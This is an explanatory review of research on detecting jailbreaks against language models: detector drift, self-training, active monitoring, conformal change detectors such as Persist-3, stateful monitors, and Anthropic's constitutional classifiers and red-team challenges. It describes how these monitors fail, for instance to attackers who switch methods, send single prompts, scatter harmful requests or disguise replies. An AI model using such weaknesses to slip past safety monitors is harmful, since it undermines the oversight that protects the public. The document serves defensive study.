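Piet and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to classify prompts as benign or malicious using labelled data from the first month, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, so accepting more false alarms would have caught more than half of the attacks it missed.

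A distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives after training, and a gradual shift is often called drift. The drift here was mild. After nine months the detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, whereas the best systems in the 1999 intrusion tests caught 19% of new attacks. Most later templates probably resembled those from the first month.

The dataset may also have made detection too easy, because nearly all the jailbreaks come from different sources than the benign prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much this can matter by training linear probes on 18 collections of prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same collections, but fell to 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. The same problem could have inflated the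 detection rates in *JailbreaksOverTime*, but it doesn't obviously explain why those rates fell over time, since the sources stayed the same.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every new prompt would be far too expensive. Piet and colleagues instead used self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train the detector on them.
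2. During the next week, the detector labels each new prompt as benign or malicious.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training data and treat the labels as correct.
4. They retrain the detector on all the data collected so far and use the new version for the following week.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week with correct human labels produced the same reduction. Both results held up when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. However, the counts are small. A 0.1% false-positive rate is about 20 benign prompts, and a 0.3% miss rate is about a dozen jailbreaks.

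The gain also depended on how the researchers trained the detector. The table shows miss rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one month of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama, one week of initial labels, weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama, one week of initial labels, monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
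| TinyLlama, a smaller model, weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama with only its final classifier trained, weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In three of the five cases, the detector did worse with self-training than with no retraining. Human labels worked well in every case. Weekly self-training did help the detector with one week of initial labels at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3%, cutting its miss rate from 4.5% to 2.7%. Most of these variants ran only once, so differences of half a percentage point may be due to chance.

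The researchers also tried to reduce costs by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about. Retraining on the most uncertain half raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly worse than not retraining. The prompts the detector labels confidently seem necessary to keep the wrong labels from doing damage.

All these comparisons hold the false-positive rate constant. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds can transfer badly to new traffic, so an operator who retrains every week would also need to check the threshold every week.

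### Why self-training can fail after a sudden change

Suppose a detector measures one feature, which is 0 for benign prompts and 10 for known attacks. Each time it is retrained, it sets its threshold halfway between the highest benign example and the lowest attack, so the threshold starts at 5. In the first week, new attacks score 8. The detector flags them, adds them to its examples of attacks and lowers the threshold to 4. In the second week, attacks at 6 lower it to 3, so the detector still catches attacks at 4 in the third week.

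Now suppose attacks at 4 appear in the first week, while the threshold is still 5. The detector labels them benign and adds them to its benign examples. The new threshold is 7, halfway between 4 and 10, so the detector also misses attacks at 6, which it would have caught before retraining. Later rounds of retraining start from these wrong labels and can make the mistake permanent.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. If a classifier makes no errors and every example then moves by less than the margin (the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples), it still labels all of them correctly and can safely train on those labels. If it starts with some errors, the guarantee weakens quickly, because the upper limit on its loss at least doubles with each round. A limit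 that starts at 0.2% passes 50% after eight rounds. The theorem therefore cannot explain why self-training worked for about 40 weeks in *JailbreaksOverTime*, where the data must have been much easier than the worst case.

Kumar and colleagues also tested self-training on classifying students in school portraits as male or female. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, and working through the decades in between raised it to 84%. In another experiment, they gradually increased the share of images from the target period instead of using intermediate ones, and self-training did not help.

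A new attack family can spread in the same way. It may be rare at first and common months later, but every prompt in it is as unfamiliar as the first. The simulated use of JailbreakChat templates largely followed this pattern, since the templates stayed fixed while their popularity changed. Self-training probably succeeded there because the original detector already recognised most of the later templates, so most of its labels were correct.

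Malware researchers have encountered the opposite case. *ADAPT* (2025) describes self-poisoning, in which a detector's labels become less reliable under drift and its errors then reinforce themselves. *MORPH* (2024) tested an older malware detector that updates itself on its own labels. The updates lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, by 2.65%. Self-poisoning affected *MORPH*'s own detector less when people labeled some of the samples.

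Evidence about how quickly real misuse changes is mixed. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreaks in real conversations had not become more complex over time. This is consistent with slow drift, but an attack can be new without being complex.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that had to change faster, sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, the company had to extend it to 15 new kinds of threat. One was requests for help with gambling, and the version in use at the end of March missed 57% of them. That version caught 97% of attacks using a new kind of role-playing jailbreak, but it also flagged 67% of benign prompts written in the same style. Sangfor chose these examples because its detector had failed on them, so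 they don't show how it performed on average.

Sangfor's system retrains the detector largely automatically, but only after staff have confirmed a new threat. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly to make the process hard to poison. Without it, an attacker might submit many borderline prompts so that the detector learns to treat them as benign. The experiments in *JailbreaksOverTime* did not cover this risk.

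Another safeguard would be to pause self-training whenever the incoming prompts change suddenly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an alarm for such changes, and it worked in 17 of 20 tests with real jailbreaks. But the jailbreaks arrived all at once, which should make them easier to notice than a new attack hidden in ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues tested another adaptive detector, which retrains only when its anomaly detector reports unfamiliar prompts. It never reacted to two new categories of misinformation because their wording looked ordinary.

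### Testing what a suspected jailbreak can unlock

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to detect attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. It relies on the idea that a universal jailbreak should also work with other harmful requests.

1. An automated filter checks the model's reply to each prompt, and only prompts that received a harmful reply go on to the next step.
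2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it contains.
3. The monitor inserts ten known harmful requests into the jailbreak, one at a time, and sends each combination to Mistral. Each request concerns a different category of harm.
4. The filter checks the ten replies. If they cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt.

Counting categories helps exclude prompts that are harmful but contain no universal jailbreak. For example, a long story written to obtain one kind of violent content may make the model ignore the inserted requests and produce that content ten times, which gives ten harmful replies but only one category. If the suspected jailbreak does nothing, Mistral should refuse most of the requests.

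At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but many of the additional misses were attempts that had failed. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% at the same false-positive rate, so active monitoring was clearly worse on the kinds of jailbreak in the dataset.

The result was very different for new kinds of attack. The researchers used two automated methods absent from the dataset to generate 56 suffixes, then combined them with 50 harmful requests, which gave 2,800 prompts but limited variety. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, active monitoring caught 79% for one method and 51% for the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Many of the attacks that active monitoring missed contained nonsensical text, which made it hard to separate the jailbreak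 from the request. A perplexity filter might have caught some of those with less computation, but the study did not include one.

Active monitoring takes a lot of computation for each prompt it examines. After the first check, it needs one language model call to separate the prompt, ten more to generate replies, and ten further checks by the filter. It also cannot stop the first harmful reply, because it needs that reply before it can start. Piet and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for showing analysts possible new threats.

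In the earlier example of a service with a million daily requests, 100 of them malicious, the analysts would have to deal with almost 10,000 false alarms a day. Some come from harmless prompts that contain words such as "wound" or "abuse", and others from harmful requests that Mistral answers even without a jailbreak. Adding active monitoring to the self-trained detector raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. At those rates, the service would catch about one more attack every ten days but have 1,000 more false alarms a day.

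Active monitoring is much more useful when a new attack appears. If all 100 malicious requests used the suffixes that active monitoring detected best, it would flag about 59 of them, compared with 12 for the self-trained detector. An analyst who confirmed the attack could then add examples of it to the detector's training data.

Active monitoring helps detect new jailbreak methods but not new harmful aims, because the filter has to flag the first reply as harmful and the ten test requests cover harms the researchers already had in mind. It would also miss jailbreaks written for a single request and those that work on the provider's model but not on Mistral.

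### Holding out whole types of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) report much better detection of unfamiliar attacks. They sorted jailbreaks by strategy, removed one type from the training data and tested a detector on that type. The detector was a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It missed between 0% and 8% of the held-out jailbreaks, compared with 1.7% when it had trained on all types.

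| Held-out type | Examples labelled by hand | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 112 | 4% |
| Acting as a superior model | 38 | 0% |
| Claiming a privileged mode | 22 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 34 | 4% |
| Making a moral argument | 10 | 8% |

The detector achieved these low miss rates without flagging many benign prompts. Its accuracy was about 99% or higher in every test, so it can have flagged at most about 2% of them.

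Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the detector did well because the held-out types resembled others in the training data. They group together the superior model, the privileged mode and the simulated jailbreak, which all rely on the pretense that normal restrictions don't apply. Whenever they held out one of these types, the other two remained in the training data. The detector most often missed moral arguments, the most distinct type.

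The explanation is plausible, but these five results are weak evidence for it. The detector missed simulated jailbreaks as often as role-playing prompts, although the training data included two types closely related to simulated jailbreaks. Role-playing is also the most common type, so removing it left the least data to train on. Moral arguments had only ten hand-labelled examples, and the researchers don't give the number of test prompts behind the 8%.

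Most of the type labels also came from a classifier that was just over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of the held-out type probably stayed in the training data under another label. A single prompt could belong to several types. Both problems would make the held-out attacks less novel than intended.

Jailbreaks of different types also had a lot in common. They were all in English, and most came from JailbreakHub, whose labels Piet and colleagues had found unreliable. Many mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, so a detector that had learned this vocabulary could recognise a jailbreak that used a new strategy. Fomin criticises another study for similarly holding out types of attack but training and testing on the same collections. Such a test doesn't show how well a detector works when both the strategy and the source are new.

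The automated attacks in *JailbreaksOverTime* also support the explanation. They looked very different from the templates people had written, and the self-trained detector missed 86% to 90% of those that worked. Hawkins and colleagues used a different detector and different training data, so the comparison is indirect. A better test would measure how far each held-out attack is from the known ones and check whether the miss rate rises with that distance.

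## A statistical test for an unknown attack method

Hawkins and colleagues held out whole types of jailbreak but did not measure how far each type was from the others. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure that distance and build a detector on it. The detector assumes that every prompt in a stream is an attack, and tests whether any attack method the operator already knows could have produced the stream. If none could, the examples the operator's defences are based on are probably out of date.

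Their detector, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. It takes the protected model's representation of each prompt and reduces it to at most 32 numbers.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt to the average prompt of each known method.
3. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual that distance would be for the method in question.
4. It takes the negative logarithm of each p-value and averages the results over the last ten prompts, separately for each method.
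5. It keeps only the smallest of these averages.
6. It raises an alarm when the smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

### From a distance to a p-value

Some attack methods produce much more varied prompts than others, so the same distance can be ordinary for one method and extreme for another. The p-value corrects for this by comparing the new prompt with calibration data, here *n* prompts from the method that the researchers did not use to compute its average:

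p-value = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts. If 49 of them are at least as far from the average as the new prompt, the p-value is 0.5. If none are, it is 0.01, the lowest possible value. A new prompt that comes from the method is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks by distance, so it has a 1% chance of being the farthest, whatever the distribution of distances.

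*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, while an operator usually has just one. With 100 calibration examples, a cutoff intended to flag 10% of normal inputs has about a 5% chance of flagging more than 15%.

The negative logarithm turns a small p-value into a large number. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.7, 0.05 becomes 3.0, and 0.01 becomes 4.6. For prompts that come from the method, these numbers average about 1. The test averages over ten prompts because one low p-value can easily occur by chance, but ten in a row are very unlikely to.

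These averages have a statistical weakness, because every p-value for a method depends on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues studied a standard test that also adds up negative logarithms of p-values and should have a 5% false-alarm rate. The actual rate was 20.5% when there were three times as many new inputs as calibration examples. Their formula gives only about 6% for ten prompts and 99 calibration examples, so the effect on a single window is small. Qian and colleagues also choose the threshold by running the detector on streams of known attacks rather than relying on the theoretical distribution. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't guarantee the same false-alarm rate on later traffic.

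### Why the detector takes the minimum

Suppose the operator knows two attack methods, A and B, which produce very different prompts. Prompts made with method A fit A well but are far from B. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the prompts failed to fit even one known method would treat this familiar attack as new. If the detector takes the minimum instead, it raises an alarm only when the prompts fit neither method. The table shows invented averages over ten prompts, with a threshold of 2.5.

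| Prompts in the window | Average for A | Average for B | Minimum | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from A | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | no |
| Ten from a new method unlike A or B | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | yes |
| Ten from a new method similar to A | 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 | no |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | yes |

The last row is a mistake, because both methods are known. It happens because Persist-3 averages before it takes the minimum, so a single method has to explain the whole window. Requiring three consecutive crossings prevents an alarm here. With four or six prompts from B instead of five, the minimum would be 2.44, so only one window crosses the threshold.

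Taking the minimum for each prompt and then averaging would avoid this mistake, but it would make new methods harder to notice because a new attack may resemble A in one prompt and B in the next. Averaging before taking the minimum detected 45.2% of switches to an unknown method, while the reverse order detected 40.0%.

Requiring several consecutive crossings also increased the detection rate. It removes many of the brief crossings that known attacks cause, so the operator can lower the threshold without getting too many false alarms. When Qian and colleagues reset the threshold for each version, the detector found 20.7% of unknown methods when it required one crossing, 46.7% with three, and 52.1% with four, but the average delay rose from about eight prompts with one crossing to ten with four.

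### How many prompts the detector needs

The theory gives a window length that is sufficient to detect a new method with a chosen probability. The important quantity is the margin, which is the average negative logarithm the new method's prompts would produce for the nearest known method, minus the threshold. The window is long enough if

*W* ≥ *b*² / (2*Δ*²) × log(*LK* / *η*)

*W* is the number of prompts in the window, *Δ* the margin, *L* the number of consecutive crossings, *K* the number of known methods and *η* the acceptable chance of a miss. The constant *b* is the largest possible negative logarithm, log(*n* + 1).

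With 99 calibration prompts for each method, ten known methods, three crossings and a 5% chance of a miss, *b* is log 100 ≈ 4.6 and the last factor is log 600 ≈ 6.4. A margin of 2 requires a window of about 17 prompts, and halving the margin to 1 quadruples the window to about 68. The three crossings add two more prompts, so the detector would need 19 or 70 prompts from the new method before the guarantee applied.

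A margin of 2 is close to the maximum of 2.1 in this example, since no average can exceed 4.6 and the threshold is 2.5. Persist-3 uses a window of ten, for which the formula requires a margin of 2.6, more than is possible here. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a window of ten may still work well in practice, but only experiments can show that it does. If the margin is zero or negative, the theorem gives no guarantee for any window length.

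### A detector that remembers the whole stream

Statisticians have long studied how to detect that a process has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes identifying unusual observations from testing whether the whole stream still behaves as it did. One of the earliest methods for streams was the Shewhart chart, used in industrial quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, explains that later methods also use past observations, which helps most when the change is small.

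Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with a detector based on one of these, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s. For each prompt, this cumulative detector takes the largest p-value across the known methods, after adding a safety margin for errors in calibration. It then updates a running total:

new total = (1 + old total) × (1 + *λ*(1 − 2*p*))

Here *p* is the adjusted p-value and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. The last factor is greater than 1 when *p* is below 0.5 and less than 1 when *p* is above 0.5. Suppose *λ* is 1 and every prompt has an adjusted p-value of 0.4, which is very weak evidence of a new method. The total starts at zero and passes 50 on the 13th prompt. In Persist-3, a p-value of 0.4 for the nearest method would give an average of 0.9 however long the stream continued, so it would never raise an alarm.

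The experiments used eleven attack methods and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each of 330 configurations, the researchers treated one method as unknown and calibrated the detectors on the others. The test streams contained 500 prompts from a known method followed by 500 from another method.

Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to an unknown method, and the cumulative detector detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method, and each raised alarms on fewer than 1% of streams that switched between known methods. Because there were only eleven attack methods, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and from 49.0% to 79.3% for the cumulative detector.

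Memory seems to account for much of the cumulative detector's advantage. When the researchers limited it to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. But a long memory can also lead to more false alarms. In a separate test, with thresholds set to allow very few false alarms, the cumulative detector raised them on none of the streams of 40 known attacks but on 14.8% of the streams of 1,000. The rate for Persist-3 rose only to 1.0%. An operator who calibrates the cumulative detector on short streams could therefore get far more false alarms than expected on longer ones.

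### New methods that resemble old ones

Detection rates varied widely between attack methods, and the margin explains most of the variation. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between the margin and Persist-3's detection rate was 0.98. Methods that stayed close to at least one known method were hard to detect, even if they were far from all the others.

This is good evidence that the detector works as the theory describes, but it is less impressive as a prediction. The margin is an average of the same numbers that the detector compares with its threshold, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Calculating the margin also requires prompts from the new method, which an operator doesn't have in advance.

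A new method can be impossible to detect this way. Qian and colleagues prove that if its prompts produce the same distribution of p-values as a known method's, no detector that uses only those p-values can tell the two methods apart, no matter how long the stream is. This could happen if the methods differ only in the part of the representation that Persist-3 discards. Keeping 32 numbers instead of eight raised Persist-3's detection rate from 35.3% to 46.7%, but keeping 64 brought no further gain.

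If Persist-3 misses a new method that resembles an old one, that may be less serious than it sounds, because an ordinary jailbreak detector trained on the old method has a better chance of recognising the new one. Persist-3 works best on methods far from all the known ones, where such detectors tend to be weakest. The two could therefore complement each other, provided that the distances Persist-3 relies on also affect how well the jailbreak detector works.

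### Adding the test to an existing detector

To test whether the combination helps, Qian and colleagues added each monitor to two detectors that judge prompts one at a time. The first, MTK, compares a prompt with reference prompts at every layer of the model. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes the second, Prompt Guard 2, as a lightweight classifier for explicit jailbreak techniques. After an alarm, the monitor escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example by sending it to stricter review.

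The researchers replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 in 50 configurations. The table covers streams that switched to an unknown method and counts only attacks that originally succeeded.

| System | Successful attacks stopped | Extra prompts escalated | Extra attacks stopped per 100 extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | none | none |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK with the cumulative detector | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
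| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | none | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 with the cumulative detector | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

MTK's 39.7% is not directly comparable with the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model, because the new test used a different mix of attacks and counted only those that had worked.

Each monitor stopped between 7 and 10 percentage points more of the successful attacks. That gain could not have been negative, because escalating additional prompts never stops fewer attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't show that their monitors are better than any other rule that escalates the same number of prompts.

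A rough calculation suggests that escalating the unflagged prompts at random might have stopped more attacks per 100 escalations than either monitor did. The streams contained 29,200 prompts, of which 1,729 were successful attacks, and MTK missed 1,047 of those. On streams of known methods, MTK flagged 62% of all prompts. If it flagged the same share here, about 11,000 prompts were left unflagged, and between nine and ten in every 100 of them were successful attacks. The same calculation for Prompt Guard 2 gives about six per 100, which is also slightly more than the monitors achieved. Persist-3 looks for unfamiliar attacks rather than effective ones, so this would not be a failure of the test, but it makes the gain in blocked attacks weak evidence of the monitor's value.

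The researchers tried one alternative, which averaged the existing detector's own risk scores over ten prompts and also required three crossings. It stopped no additional attacks with either detector, but it had a stricter limit on false alarms than Persist-3, so the comparison isn't fair.

The replay also assumes that escalating a prompt always prevents the harm. In practice, a reviewer may approve a harmful request, or an attacker may change methods after the first refusal, and replaying a recording can't show either.

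### Ordinary requests in the stream

The most restrictive assumption is that the stream contains only attacks. Persist-3 has no examples of ordinary requests, and a harmless question about cooking, like a new attack, is probably far from every known attack method. On normal traffic, the detector would presumably start raising alarms almost immediately and continue to do so. Qian and colleagues did not test it on legitimate users.

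When attacks are rare, most of the prompts that even a good misuse detector flags are harmless, so passing only those prompts to Persist-3 would not isolate the attacks. The detector would also remove the attacks it failed to recognise, which are the ones Persist-3 should reveal. If an operator had a stream of only attacks, refusing every prompt would be simpler than testing for new methods. An alarm would still help analysts, who could collect examples of the new method and retrain other detectors.

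A monitor can combine evidence from several prompts even when attacks are mixed with benign traffic. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model. With ten benign conversations for every malicious one, it caught between 81% and 87% of simulated cyberattacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of the benign conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate.

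With 100 benign conversations for each malicious one, the figures were 65.8% for the grouped monitor and 55% for the separate one, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The lower false-positive rate explains some of that drop. Grouping still helped, but malicious requests may be far rarer on a real service than one in 100.

### Attackers who switch methods

Persist-3 also works best when an attacker keeps using one method for at least twelve prompts, because each decision depends on the last twelve. The table shows how the results changed when the researchers varied the length of a run, which is a series of consecutive prompts from one method.

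| Prompts in each run | Runs detected, unknown methods only | Runs of unknown methods detected, alternating with known ones | Alternating streams with at least one such detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 8% | 61% |
| 12 | 55% | 45% | 68% |
| 24 | 57% | 46% | 65% |

When the attacker alternated between the unknown method and a known one every three prompts, the detector missed most individual runs of the unknown method but still detected it at some point in 61% of the streams. An attacker who could see the detector's scores and use them to time each switch would probably do better, but the researchers did not test this.

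Fast switching between known methods causes the opposite error. In another test, Persist-3 raised a false alarm on 61% of streams that switched every five prompts, compared with 2.7% of those that switched every 40. An operator who combined the attacks from all accounts into one stream would mix different people's methods in much the same way. Keeping a separate stream for each account avoids this, but attackers may switch accounts, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes about defences that track each user's history.

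### An attacker who sends one prompt

Persist-3 cannot raise an alarm before the third prompt in a stream, so someone who sends one or two prompts from a new account will not trigger it. In the experiments with 40 prompts after the switch, successful detections took about nine prompts on average. The prompts sent before each alarm would have reached the model unless another detector stopped them.

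Lowering the requirement to one prompt would not solve this. With 99 calibration examples per method, the strongest possible result is that the prompt lies farther from each known method than all of that method's calibration examples do. That would be reasonable evidence that the prompt does not come from a known attack method, but many harmless prompts would give the same result.

A single prompt can still contribute to an alarm if other people use the same method. Over two months, six testers tried to defeat the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, often reusing variants of a jailbreak under different user names. The monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but this helps more against later users of a method than against the first. If an attacker invents a method, uses it once and never shares it, the operator has to recognise the attack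 from that one prompt or from the model's reply.

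## Classifiers trained on invented attacks, and repair after a first sighting

When an attack is used only once, a developer has no earlier examples to learn from, but can invent attacks in advance and train a classifier on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One classifier screens what users write, and another screens the model's replies. Language models wrote the attacks in the training data, guided by rules that people wrote.

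### From written rules to training examples

The rules, which the researchers call a constitution, describe forbidden and allowed content in plain language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers turn the rules into training data as follows:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes prompts for each category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies.
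2. Another language model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes further attacks, some of which extend over several turns.
5. The researchers add a large collection of harmless prompts and replies to reduce false alarms.

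The input classifier judges the whole prompt. The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, so after every token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. It can't undo that decision, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. The training takes this into account by using

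training estimate = (1 − *ω*) × latest estimate + *ω* × highest estimate so far

The researchers start with *ω* at 0, which makes training more stable, and raise it to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the estimates after three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. After the third token, the training estimate is 0.3 if *ω* is 0 and 0.7 if *ω* is 1. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would have stopped the reply at the second token, so the later drop to 0.3 would make no difference.

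### New methods and new harms

Even if a jailbreak's method is new, the output classifier may recognise the harmful reply, so the attacker has to disguise the reply as well as the request.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack an early version of the system. About 14% succeeded against a model that relied only on its own training to refuse. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

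Watching replies does not help with a harm that the rules leave out, because the classifier was trained on no examples of it. Once someone thinks of the harm, the developers can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain, which is much faster than collecting real attacks.

### Tests of the 2025 system

For the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues combined existing jailbreaks, methods from their own testing and changes to the text such as translation. They applied these to ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded any prompt that failed against a model not trained to refuse. A held-out set of 5,681 prompts used only methods and changes absent from the variations in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks alone and more than 95% with the classifiers. Detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation.

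These results are better evidence about new attack methods than results on familiar ones. But the same team chose both the training variations and the held-out methods, and it used its collection of jailbreaks to set the thresholds. All ten questions concerned a harm that the rules already named.

The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, they raised the refusal rate by a statistically insignificant 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

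Before these automated tests, the researchers had invited 405 people to attack a prototype with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on all ten questions, though nine did on more than six.

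However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it far too strict to deploy. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and blocked more of the recorded attacks, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat it. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

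Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making such weapons takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them. Based on the best participant's results, they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

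That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult, but in the tests only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. An attacker might also find some of the missing answers elsewhere. Willison's objection is strongest for harms that require only one or two answers, and the focus on universal jailbreaks largely excludes such harms.

Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. It reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

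The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or make the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. These attacks also made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. But the size of the loss varied, so Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that weakened the model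 less.

They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt. This made disguised replies easier to recognise but cost 50% more to run than the earlier design. To reduce the cost, they built a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's internal representations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

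final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training the probe presented a problem, because each training label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

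weight at token *t* = exp(*z*_t / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ / *τ*)

Here *z*_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and *τ* is a constant set to 1. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The harmless opening therefore has little influence on training, while a confident false alarm has a large influence. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single odd word from stopping a reply.

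With the probe's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as the separate classifier with almost no extra computation, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Their mistakes differed enough that combining them worked better than using either alone.

This is far better than the results of Wang and colleagues, whose probes missed most attacks from unfamiliar collections. The comparison is loose, though, because Cunningham and colleagues trained on much more varied data and tested on attacks by new writers without excluding the methods used in training. Many of the methods in the test were therefore probably familiar.

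People then attacked the complete systems. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The first row of the table is their own version of the 2025 design, and the compute it uses is the baseline for the other rows.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
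|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of computing. Anthropic reports that it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison, from 0.073% of traffic with the earlier design to 0.05% with the final system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, before stricter limits on false alarms applied. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

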